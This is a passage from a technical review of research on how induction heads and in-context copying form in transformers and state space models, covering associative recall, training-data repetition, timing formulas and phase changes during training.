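| Attention | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 98.9% | 6% | 98.9% | 8% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 5% | 5% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% | 1% | 2% | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 2% | 2% | 29.9% |

The transformer and Based both use two-layer induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieve the answer in the first layer. Two other architectures stayed below 10%. Mamba shows that a model can be good at recall without the two-layer structure, although Mamba was somewhat less reliable than the transformer.

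The Based architecture has no previous-token head. It alternates short convolutions with linear attention. A short convolution mixes the numbers at each position with those from the last few positions, so it can bring information about a key to the value next to it. Linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention and works with a fixed-size state, can then look the value up.

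Every Mamba layer has a short convolution before the part that updates the state, covering four positions by default. Mamba still learned the task when Arora and colleagues shortened the convolution to two positions, but failed when they shortened it to one or removed it. A convolution that covers one position doesn't include the previous token, so Mamba seems to need the same information as an induction head.

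The researchers then intervened inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten trained versions that had learned the task reasonably well, the first layer's convolution carried information about a key past its value to the position of the *next* key. In the sequence above, information about A would reach the first C, where the convolution can combine it with the 2 in between. The state then stores the combination and retrieves it when the query arrives. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, because it links the key and the value before it looks up the answer. That is reasonable if induction means these two steps. But Mamba performs both steps within one layer and without attention heads, so it implements the same algorithm as transformers with a different structure.

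### When the key is not next to the value

A short convolution is an easy solution when each value comes right after its key. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, associative treecall, in which related symbols can be further apart and the distance between them varies, so a fixed shift cannot link them. They generated strings from a random grammar whose rules expand one symbol into several, which gives each string a tree structure. The model then had to recover a relation between two symbols in the tree. This is a little like reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then saying who ate the chicken.

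On this task, the transformer and Based again relied mostly on induction. The normal version of Mamba again retrieved the answer in a single layer and performed best overall. This time, Mamba also learned the task without its short convolutions. At a width of 256, this version gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. The answer now came back mainly when the researchers restored the value, which showed that Mamba without convolutions had learned a two-layer form of induction.

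The result suggests that quite different networks can learn two-layer induction when they lack an easier way to link two tokens. It also makes Mamba's failure on ordinary associative recall harder to understand, because layers that could link distant symbols in a tree could presumably have linked neighbouring ones too. But the two tasks differ in several ways. The tree task used only 20 symbols, and its grammar made some pairs more likely than others, so a model could partly guess the answer.

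Researchers disagree about whether Mamba needs its convolutions. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained a one-layer Mamba on a version of associative recall with several queries, and it was 99% accurate with the convolution and 98% without. But Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that a simplified Mamba block failed completely when they removed its convolution.

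Some of this disagreement may come from how the models were trained. Okpekpe and Orvieto ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that Mamba learned these tasks only within a very narrow range of learning rates (the size of each training step), while transformers learned them across a wide range. A failure in one study could mean that the researchers missed the right learning rate, although Arora and colleagues also tried many.

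The simplified model that Koren and colleagues used has a more basic problem, because what it stores at each step depends only on the current input. Without a convolution, nothing connects a value to the key before it. The full version of Mamba also weakens what it stored earlier by an amount that depends on the current token. This might leave some trace of which tokens were adjacent, but none of these studies shows that Mamba uses it.

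Convolutions also helped attention. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added one before the queries, keys and values of a one-layer transformer, its accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. Applying it to the keys alone was enough, as the results with smeared keys would suggest. They report that applying it to the values alone was also enough. This is more puzzling, because a backward-looking convolution on the values would let a head that finds an earlier copy of a key retrieve what came before it, while the task requires what came after.

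### How much can a fixed state remember?

Koren and colleagues worked out how recall happens inside the simplified Mamba. The convolution pairs each key with the value after it, and the layer adds every pair to one table of numbers:

H = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are lists of numbers that represent the i-th key and value, and F is the number of facts. To look up a query q, the model multiplies the table by it:

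Hq = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … + v_F(k_F · q)

If the lists for different keys are nearly perpendicular, only the matching key gives a large product, and the result is close to that key's value. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, which programs use to store and look up pairs. When they converted the state of a trained model back into tokens, they could see the stored pairs.

The other facts each add a little noise. For a single query, Koren and colleagues estimate the probability of correct recall as

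p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, D is the model's width, N is the size of the state for each channel, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With V = 1,024, D = 64 and N = 16, the formula gives a probability of 97% for 16 facts, 44% for 64 and 4% for 256. To remember 64 facts as reliably as 16, the model would have to be two and a half times as wide.

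Koren and colleagues also prove that every model with a fixed-size state has a similar limit. The memory it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Attention avoids this limit by keeping information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. When Koren and colleagues tested larger Mamba-2 models trained on ordinary text, accuracy fell at every model size as the number of facts increased, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

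Transformers and state space models improve at copying from context in different ways. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested this by asking models to reproduce a whole string. A 12-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy, while a 12-layer Mamba of the same width scored 0%. Doubling Mamba's depth raised its accuracy to 16%, but widening it to the same parameter count raised it to 100%. On associative recall, extra width did not help a one-layer transformer, but even the narrowest two-layer transformer succeeded.

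Capacity probably isn't the only thing that limits recall in a trained state space model. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied some of Mamba's internal activity in one layer by two or five. Its accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%, without retraining or a larger state. They changed 668 of the 768 components they had identified, so the experiment gives little evidence about which of them do the recall.

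### What the need to copy determines

The need to copy from context does not guarantee that a transformer will develop any particular structure. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on the same task, and the one-layer models failed at it. Induction heads form only if the architecture can support them and training reaches that solution.

Copying from context seems to require two steps. The model has to link each token to the one before it, and later use that link to retrieve the right token. Most of the successful models do this, whether the first step uses a previous-token head, a smeared key or a short convolution. The one-layer Mamba that learned recall without a convolution may be an exception, so it is not certain that both steps are necessary.

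The architecture then determines most of the remaining structure. In an ordinary transformer, first-layer keys contain no information about earlier tokens, and only attention moves information between positions. Two attention heads in different layers are therefore the obvious solution, though pointer arithmetic is another possible arrangement.

This makes the functional explanation narrower but testable. The explanation for the feed-forward loop was convincing partly because biologists could say what the loop's extra arrow added to a plain chain. The previous-token head adds a link between neighbouring tokens, so it should matter less in a model that gets this link in another way. If that is right, previous-token heads should be rarer in transformers with smeared keys or KV shifting, just as induction heads were rarer in models with a copying component. If they were equally common, either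 they have other important uses or they form for reasons unrelated to copying. Xu and colleagues have released both versions of their 2.9-billion-parameter model, so other researchers could count the heads without training new models.

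## What in the training data makes induction heads form?

In the recall tasks above, a model has to copy because the answer appears only in the context. In ordinary text, a model can predict many tokens from grammar or general knowledge, and copying helps only at some positions. Whether induction heads form should therefore depend on how often and how much copying helps in the training text.

Copying can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The later model was much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

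*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider, measures two properties of a text that matter here. Frequency is the share of positions whose token has already appeared in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats after which the same token follows as before. Take this example:

> Dr Lee met Ana. Dr Lee thanked Ana again

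There are ten tokens, counting the full stop. Three of them repeat an earlier one ("Dr", "Lee" and "Ana"), so the frequency is 0.3. Only "Dr" is followed by the same token both times, so the reliability is one third.

A simple calculation shows why reliability matters. Suppose the earlier continuation follows again with probability r, and the model would otherwise give it probability p. If the model learns to give it probability r instead, the average loss at these positions falls by

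gain = r · ln(r / p) + (1 − r) · ln[(1 − r) / (1 − p)].

When p is 0.001, the gain is 5.9 if r is 0.9 but only 0.37 if r is 0.1. If p already equals r, the gain is zero, however often the pair recurs. For example, copying "York" after "New" helps little if the model already predicts it.

### How much repetition is enough?

Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 collection. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 24 layers and 350 million. The researchers varied the batch size, the number of sequences a model processes before each weight update, from 4 to 512 with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens. They also varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16.

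No induction heads formed in the models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Prefix-matching scores in these models were not low, but a head with only a few positions to attend to can score well by chance. In simulations of random attention, a score had to reach 0.72 with 4 tokens, or 0.16 with 16, to stand out from chance. With 32 tokens, any induction heads that formed were very weak.

Short contexts contain few repeated pairs. The table gives averages for CC100. Its last column multiplies the two before it, so it is approximate.

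| Context size | Frequency | Reliability | Repeated pairs per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 17.3% | 7.1% | 12 |
| 256 | 31.5% | 9.5% | 30 |
| 1,024 | 45.7% | 13.8% | 63 |

The scarcity of repeats explains the failure better than the short context does. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens. He suggested that the minimum context length depends on the dataset rather than on the model.

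Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition while holding the context at 64 tokens. They did this by selecting passages, because editing repeats out of natural text would have broken its syntax. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. As the share increased, prefix-matching scores rose more steeply and ended higher. The share had no statistically significant effect on when the scores began to rise, but they tested so few settings that they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

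For finer control, they generated text from the statistics of which token follows which in CC100, and set the frequency and reliability of repeats in the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination. At a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, even when the frequency was 0.9. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed whenever the reliability was 0.3 or more. Aoyama and colleagues summarised the boundary as

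reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378).

On this curve, the best head's fitted prefix-matching score is 0.5. Reaching that score requires a reliability of about 89% when the frequency is 1%, 37% when it is 10% and 20% when it is 50%.

The number of repeated pairs is therefore not enough to predict whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced them, but a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, though both give the same number of repeated pairs. The gain formula helps explain this. If p is 0.001 in both cases, copying lowers the loss by 0.59 per token when repeats are rare and reliable, and by 0.33 when they are common and unreliable. The real difference is probably larger. When nine tokens in ten are repeats, a model can do fairly well by favouring every token that has already appeared, without matching the current token to an earlier one.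 If that raises p to 0.03, the gain from copying falls to about 0.05.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. At the average frequency for 64-token passages of CC100, the boundary would require a reliability of about 30%. The actual average is 7%, yet induction heads still form. One likely reason is that repetition in natural text is uneven. Some passages repeat far more than others, and a name probably predicts its continuation more reliably than "the" does. The generated text applied one rate of repetition to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this is a sensible simulation of natural language.

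In a third experiment, they generated data from nine artificial languages. The languages differed in whether the current token affects which token is likely to come next (local dependency), whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, and how common different tokens were. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no language produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, every language with local dependency did. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary, only one language did. It had local dependency, categories, and a few very common tokens alongside many rare ones.

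When models were trained on languages without local dependency but with high repetition, no head had a high prefix-matching score. The models still learned to copy, and some heads directly raised the probability of the right token. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain this and suggest that these models may use a different mechanism. If so, data that make copying useful do not always produce induction heads, even in a transformer that could form them.

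### Predicting when the heads form

Batch size and context size also affect when induction heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, including six from the Pythia family, the largest of which has 6.9 billion parameters. The number of training tokens at which the prefix-matching score starts to rise is

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where B is the batch size and C is the context size. Model size made no detectable difference, so the formula leaves it out. However, all six Pythia models used the same batch size and context, which means that the evidence from models above 350 million parameters comes from a single configuration.

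For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the calculation is

N ≈ 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9 ≈ 46 million tokens.

Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates.

Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 23%, but increases the predicted number of tokens by 55% because each update uses twice as many. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%.

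The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula predicts, because both counts include the tokens per update, which the researchers set themselves and varied over a very wide range. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the number of updates. The next table compares the formula's predictions with averages over three runs with different seeds, converted from logarithms that appear to be base 10.

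| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula fails for very short contexts. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, it predicts that induction heads will form after about 9 million tokens, but none had formed after 1 billion. Aoyama and colleagues left such models out of the fit. The formula describes when induction heads form in text with enough repetition, but it can't be used to determine whether a text has enough.

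It also seems to fail for long contexts. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a context of 8,192 tokens. If each update used about 1 million tokens, the batch size was 128, and the formula gives

N ≈ 574,000 × 21.3 × 30.7 ≈ 0.37 billion tokens,

or about 360 updates. This is only arithmetic, and neither paper reports it. Aoyama and colleagues cite a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens from the earlier work, which is three to eight times later, but they do not compare it with their formula. (Olsson and colleagues also give a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion, which would make the gap larger.) The slightly different coefficients from the runs with three seeds give 0.40 billion, so uncertainty in the fit is unlikely to be the main reason.

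A more likely explanation is that longer contexts eventually stop helping. In the table, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have reduced the number of updates by 35%, but reduced it by only 11%. If a longer context made no further difference beyond 1,024 tokens, a model with a batch size of 128 would still need about 970 updates. At 1 million tokens per update, that is 1 billion tokens, the lower end of the reported range. Aoyama and colleagues similarly suggest that the benefits of more tokens per update and more repetition level off, while a longer context keeps making the right token harder to find. They caution that they have not shown this to be the cause.

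Learning-rate warm-up, the gradual increase to the peak rate at the start of most training runs, may also contribute. In the runs by Aoyama and colleagues, warm-up took only the first 1% of training. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, it ended after about 610 updates, long before the heads formed. Their formula has no term for the learning rate, and all the models they trained themselves had the same peak rate.

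Olsson and colleagues checked that the change in their models did not coincide with a scheduled change in learning rate or the end of warm-up. The schedule therefore probably did not trigger the change suddenly, but a long warm-up could still have delayed the heads by making early updates less effective. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, and the rate rises linearly over W updates, the first s updates of warm-up make as much progress as s² / (2W) updates at the full rate. On that assumption, a warm-up of about 1,300 updates could delay the heads from 0.37 to 1 billion tokens, but delaying them to 3 billion would require more than 11,000 updates of warm-up. Warm-up might therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

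### Rare items that come in bursts

Several years earlier, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) had linked in-context learning to the training data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used sequences of images instead of text. Each sequence had eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a final character whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or look it up in the sequence. To test whether the model had learned to look labels up, they gave it new characters with randomly assigned labels.

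Some training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the final character had already appeared three times. As the share of bursty sequences rose, looking labels up became more accurate and memorisation got worse. The same happened as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In terms of the gain formula, bursts create more opportunities to copy, and rarity keeps p low because the model has fewer chances to memorise the label. Names and technical terms often have both properties, since they are rare overall but recur within a document.

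Word frequencies in natural text are also skewed, with a few words very common and most rare. In a Zipfian distribution, the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a, and the exponent a is close to 1 in many languages. With 1,600 items and an exponent of 1, the ten most common items make up 37% of all occurrences, and the rarer half make up 9%.

Chan and colleagues found that the model looked labels up less accurately as skew increased. With an exponent of zero, where all characters are equally common, it looked labels up but didn't memorise them. At an exponent of about 1, a single model could both memorise the common characters and look up new ones. In Aoyama and colleagues' artificial language, a skewed distribution helped induction heads form. They held the frequency and reliability of repeats fixed, while skew in the image experiment also made common labels easier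 to memorise, which may explain the different results.

Chan and colleagues measured accuracy and did not look for induction heads, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about the heads. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the same properties also enable learning in a simplified, three-parameter model of how induction heads form.

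### Changing how much copying counts

Changing how much a text repeats itself usually changes other things about it too. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) kept the text the same and changed how much certain tokens counted in training a two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer with no MLP layers. For each token and each head, they estimated how the head's role in the model would change if that token counted slightly more. From these estimates they derived a single score for each token. The tokens that stand out on this score tend to be ones that complete a repeated pair. In a scientific abstract, for example, rare biological terms stood out only from their second appearance.

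They then trained four models at each of four settings, multiplying the loss on the selected tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, the repeats were still in the text, but predicting them correctly no longer lowered the loss. This almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and reach higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

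Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. That suggests they form largely because they help with copying, at least in a model this small. But the re-weighting also affected how heads responded to parts of words, word endings and numbers, which previous-token heads could plausibly help predict.

Another difficulty is that Wang and Murfet chose the tokens using estimates from a model that already had induction heads, so they selected tokens partly by their connection to the structure they wanted to change. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead ignored the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair, and also found fewer and weaker induction heads.

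The models in these text experiments were all trained to predict the next token, but how much they needed to copy depended on the text, the context length and the tokenizer. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues measured an average reliability of 14% in CC100 and 54% in the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with other kinds of text. Cutting the text into shorter contexts removes repeats. So does using a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, because it splits fewer words into pieces. On CC100, reliability is 17% with T5's tokenizer, which has about 32,000 tokens, and 12% with Llama 3's, which has about 128,000.

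These results test the fourth condition for a functional motif, that induction heads should not form if copying never helps. When copying no longer lowered the loss in Wang and Murfet's models, the heads almost never formed. They also did not form within the training run at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, where copying could still have improved predictions slightly. The benefit probably has to be large enough for the circuit to form before the model gets most of that benefit from simpler ways of predicting the same tokens.

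## Why do they form abruptly, and do they last?

The timing formula predicts when induction heads start to form, but not how fast they form. Olsson and colleagues found that, in the models they trained, the heads formed within a small fraction of training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. They called this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The usual explanation for the speed is that the parts of the circuit help little until all of them work.

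### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) before the phase change and about 0.4 nats afterwards. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. For a difference of 0.15, the ratio is about 1.16.

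Before the change, the loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token of the text, but afterwards it kept falling. The score then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in both two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. The ordinary one-layer model never improved much.

The change also shows up as a bump in the training loss. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, and the phase change was the only period in which it briefly fell faster. The training loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities make no visible difference to it, so a visible bump suggests that many predictions changed at once. Olsson and colleagues also tracked 10,000 individual token predictions and reduced the variation among them to two main dimensions. Models with more than one layer changed direction sharply in this space during the phase change.

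The paper puts that window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in its main argument, but at about 1 to 3 billion in its description of the small models. Those models' learning-rate warm-up ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the second range, so it may have affected the timing. But the one-layer models had the same warm-up and showed no bump, so the warm-up can't be the whole cause of the phase change.

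The evidence that induction heads form abruptly is also better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved each small model every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so the shape of the change is clear. They saved the six larger models only 14 or 15 times, doubling the number of steps each time. Two of those snapshots came at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, and the next came at 4.3 billion or later. A change that took a billion tokens could therefore look like a single jump. They acknowledge that having so few snapshots makes it less surprising that two changes seem to coincide.

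### Parts that need each other

A toy model with three weights shows how steady training can produce a sudden drop in the loss. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three parts of a circuit, and suppose that the circuit's output is their product. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²,

which is zero when abc = 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. For a, this gives

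da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

If b and c are both 0.01, then bc is 0.0001, and a hardly changes even though the loss is far from its minimum. The same holds for b and c. If the three weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their common value x follows

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³).

While x is small, the last factor is close to 1, so growing from x₀ to x takes about 1/x₀ − 1/x units of time. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 100 − 10 = 90 units.

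| Value of each weight | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 98.1 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 0.037 |

The loss falls by only 0.2% in the first 90 units of time, and more than two thirds of the total fall happens between times 98.1 and 99.5. The weights never jump. They have doubled by time 50, but this raises their product only from one millionth to eight millionths, far too little to show in the loss.

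The length of the plateau depends on how many parts have to develop together. If b and c already equal 1, a grows quickly from the start and reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units of time. If only c equals 1, a and b take 5.3 units to reach 0.9, and if all three have to grow, they take 99.5. The length also depends on the starting values. When the weights start at 0.001, three take about 1,000 units, while two take only 7.6.

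*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses a more general version of this toy, in which each of the three parts is a list of numbers. The paper proves that the point where every weight is zero is a saddle point, meaning that the loss is flat there but falls in some directions and rises in others. In the simple version above, moving all three weights from zero to 0.01 lowers the loss by about one millionth. Moving one of them to -0.01 instead raises the loss by the same amount. When training starts near such a point, the loss provides very little information about which way to move the weights.

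### Supplying some of the parts in advance

To test whether induction circuits behave like the toy model, the same researchers trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. With five possible labels, blind guessing would be right 20% of the time.

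The models first plateaued at 50% accuracy, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). At that point they had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, but not how to tell which was right. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

The researchers next gave a model working versions of parts of the circuit from the start of training, which they call clamping, and let it learn the rest. The model had a single active head in its second layer. In the first-layer step, the model attends to the previous token and records it. In matching, it uses that record to find the right label, and in copying, it turns the attended label into a prediction.

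| Parts supplied | Parts the model learned | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention pattern only | The rest | Much the same |
| First-layer step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
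| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential |

The researchers conclude that the abrupt change results mainly from three interacting parts. In their experiments, copying could be the bottleneck, although earlier work had treated it as easy and concentrated on matching, the step that finds the right position. Increasing the number of possible labels slowed the learning of copying without affecting matching, while increasing the number of characters slowed matching without affecting copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in language models.

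The experiment also shows why measurements taken during ordinary training can mislead. A common method is to save snapshots of a model, replace every part of the circuit except one with a perfect version, and see how well the model does. By this measure, copying seemed to form abruptly too, but it formed smoothly when the other parts worked throughout training. Similarly, in the toy model, a rises sharply in ordinary training only because b and c rise with it. A jump in the prefix-matching score therefore doesn't show that finding the right position is hard to learn gradually.

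The circuit's interdependent parts are steps in a computation, and several heads can carry out the same step. In the full model, the strongest of the eight second-layer heads reached 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven did about as well without it. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Models trained with only one second-layer head still solved the task, but their loss dropped later. Extra heads therefore seem to make the circuit easier to learn, even when the finished model doesn't need them.

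### Which part forms first?

In the toy model, no weight can grow much before the others do. Real attention gives a transformer a better start. The softmax divides attention evenly when all the scores are zero, so an untrained head adds a weak average of the whole context, which already contains the right answer.

Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified transformer in which training can change the weights along only 19 dimensions, three of which make up the induction circuit. They counted each part of the circuit as formed once its strength, which starts at zero, passed one half. They proved that copying forms first, then matching, then attention to the previous token, which is the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them.

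Copying can start to form at once, because predicting an average of the context is better than predicting nothing. Once it has formed, the model benefits somewhat from attending more to the right label. The untrained first layer helps a little, since the average it records at each label includes the item just before that label. When the second layer begins to use this faint record, a sharper one becomes much more useful, and the first layer quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

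The number of item-label pairs, N, determines how faint these signals are. The waiting time for copying is proportional to N, and the waiting time for the whole circuit is proportional to N², at least when N is large. The square comes roughly from multiplying two attention weights that both shrink as N grows. With ten pairs, an untrained first-layer head at the last label puts 1/20 of its attention on the last item, and an untrained second-layer head at the query puts 1/21 of its attention on that label. The product is 1/420. With 20 pairs, it is 1/1,640, about a quarter as large, so doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long.

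The proof of the timing relies on several simplifying assumptions: only the three important strengths can change, they start at exactly zero, every update uses the whole distribution of possible sequences, and the query always repeats the last item. Simulations confirmed the quadratic growth in the simplified model.

The task also has only one useful match however long the context is, so each additional pair is a distraction. In ordinary text, by contrast, a longer context contains more repeats, which probably explains why Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer, up to a point. Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursty text may help because it puts repeats close together and so shortens the context that matters.

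### The simpler solution on the plateau

Models on the plateau already use the context, but crudely. The image-and-label models chose between the two labels they had just seen, and the copying part in Muşat and colleagues' transformer first learned to predict an average. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, by Edelman and colleagues, found a similar stage in two-layer transformers that learned Markov chains. These models first ignored the context, then predicted each symbol from how often it had appeared so far, and later switched rapidly to predicting it from what had followed the current symbol earlier.

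An example shows why the middle stage is a reasonable solution but a poor final one. Suppose a sequence has two symbols and switches from one to the other 90% of the time. Each symbol makes up about half the sequence, so counting symbols gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Counting what follows each symbol gives

−0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution may delay the better one. If so, the plateau may include time for training to move the model away from a strategy that already works fairly well, in addition to the time that small weights need to grow.

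More complicated tasks can produce several abrupt changes. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer from examples which of several tasks a prompt required, when the answer did not appear in the prompt. The models went through several phases, each with a different circuit, using first only the query, then part of the context, and finally the complete examples. A single abrupt change is therefore characteristic of the copying task rather than of in-context learning in general.

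### Can one head form abruptly by itself?

The clamping experiments isolated matching and copying, but none left the model to learn only the first-layer step, so they don't show whether that step would form smoothly on its own. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied this step with a single attention layer. The model read a random sequence and had to output the previous token at every position, which is what a previous-token head does.

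They used a Bayesian approach, starting from a distribution over random weights and calculating how probable each attention pattern becomes after P training examples. This probability depends mainly on how evenly the head attends to the whole context and how strongly it attends to the previous position. A function of these two quantities plays the role of energy in physics, and the most probable pattern has the lowest value.

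For ordinary softmax attention, this function can have two low points, one with nearly even attention and one with attention to the previous token. The second gets deeper as the number of examples grows. In Lavie and colleagues' main illustration, it becomes the deeper of the two at about 300 examples, and the most probable pattern switches to attention to the previous token. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and melting ice is a standard example. In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, attention to the whole context first grows continuously from zero and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues confirmed this difference by sampling from the calculated probabilities and by training networks in the usual way.

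The result complicates the explanation based on interacting parts, because here a single head changes abruptly without depending on a later head. But the horizontal axis shows the number of training examples, and each point describes the most probable solution for that amount of data, whether or not training would find it. Olsson and colleagues observed a change during single training runs. Their models never saw the same text twice, so longer training also meant more data, but a model partway through a run may not have reached the most probable solution. The theory also assumes very wide networks.

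Lavie and colleagues add that formulas for how long each stage takes don't show whether the change is a true phase transition or is fast but continuous. The toy model illustrates the difficulty, since its loss drops suddenly although every weight changes smoothly. The loss curves of real language models are consistent with either description.

### What abruptness proves

The toy model contains no tokens, context or copying. Any structure whose parts multiply together can show the same plateau and drop, whatever its function. If Lavie and colleagues are right, even a single head can form abruptly. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about how many parts depend on one another, and no evidence of what those parts are for.

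The bump in the loss is more informative, because it shows that whatever formed in that window improved prediction, though not which component was responsible. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads in different layers. That would allow induction heads to form, along with many other mechanisms that need more than one layer. They would all form at about the same time, so each would seem connected to the improvement. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so this is a greater concern for them than for two-layer models.

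Interventions give better evidence than timing alone. The smeared-key results match the prediction of an account based on interacting parts, since a model that has the link to the previous token from the start has less to learn before the rest becomes useful. They don't show whether induction heads form because of literal copying or because of something else that the same link makes possible.

Gradual formation wouldn't show that a structure has no function, either. In the toy model, a grows smoothly when b and c are already in place, and it lowers the loss just as much. Induction heads can also form more gradually when training doesn't reward copying. Experiments that change what training rewards, such as Wang and Murfet's, are therefore a better test of function than how suddenly the heads appear.

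### Do induction heads last?

In some small models, the ability to use the context disappears again. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on images and labels that a model could either memorise or look up in the sequence. The models learned to look labels up, but with much longer training they went back to relying on memory. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that the ability was disappearing. Penalising large weights seemed to make the ability last longer.

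The gain formula for copying suggests why this can happen. As the model memorises more labels, it gives the right ones a higher probability without copying, so the gain from copying shrinks towards zero. In the clamping experiments, the labels changed in every sequence, so memorisation could never replace copying. Whether in-context learning fades therefore depends as much on the training data as on the circuit.

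*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the final strategy mixes memory and context. The model memorizes which label goes with an image, but uses that memory only to choose among labels that appear in the sequence. This strategy competes with in-context learning and eventually replaces it, but the two share parts of their circuits, so some parts of a circuit can remain after their original function is gone. In this setting, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly without the slower strategy developing alongside it.

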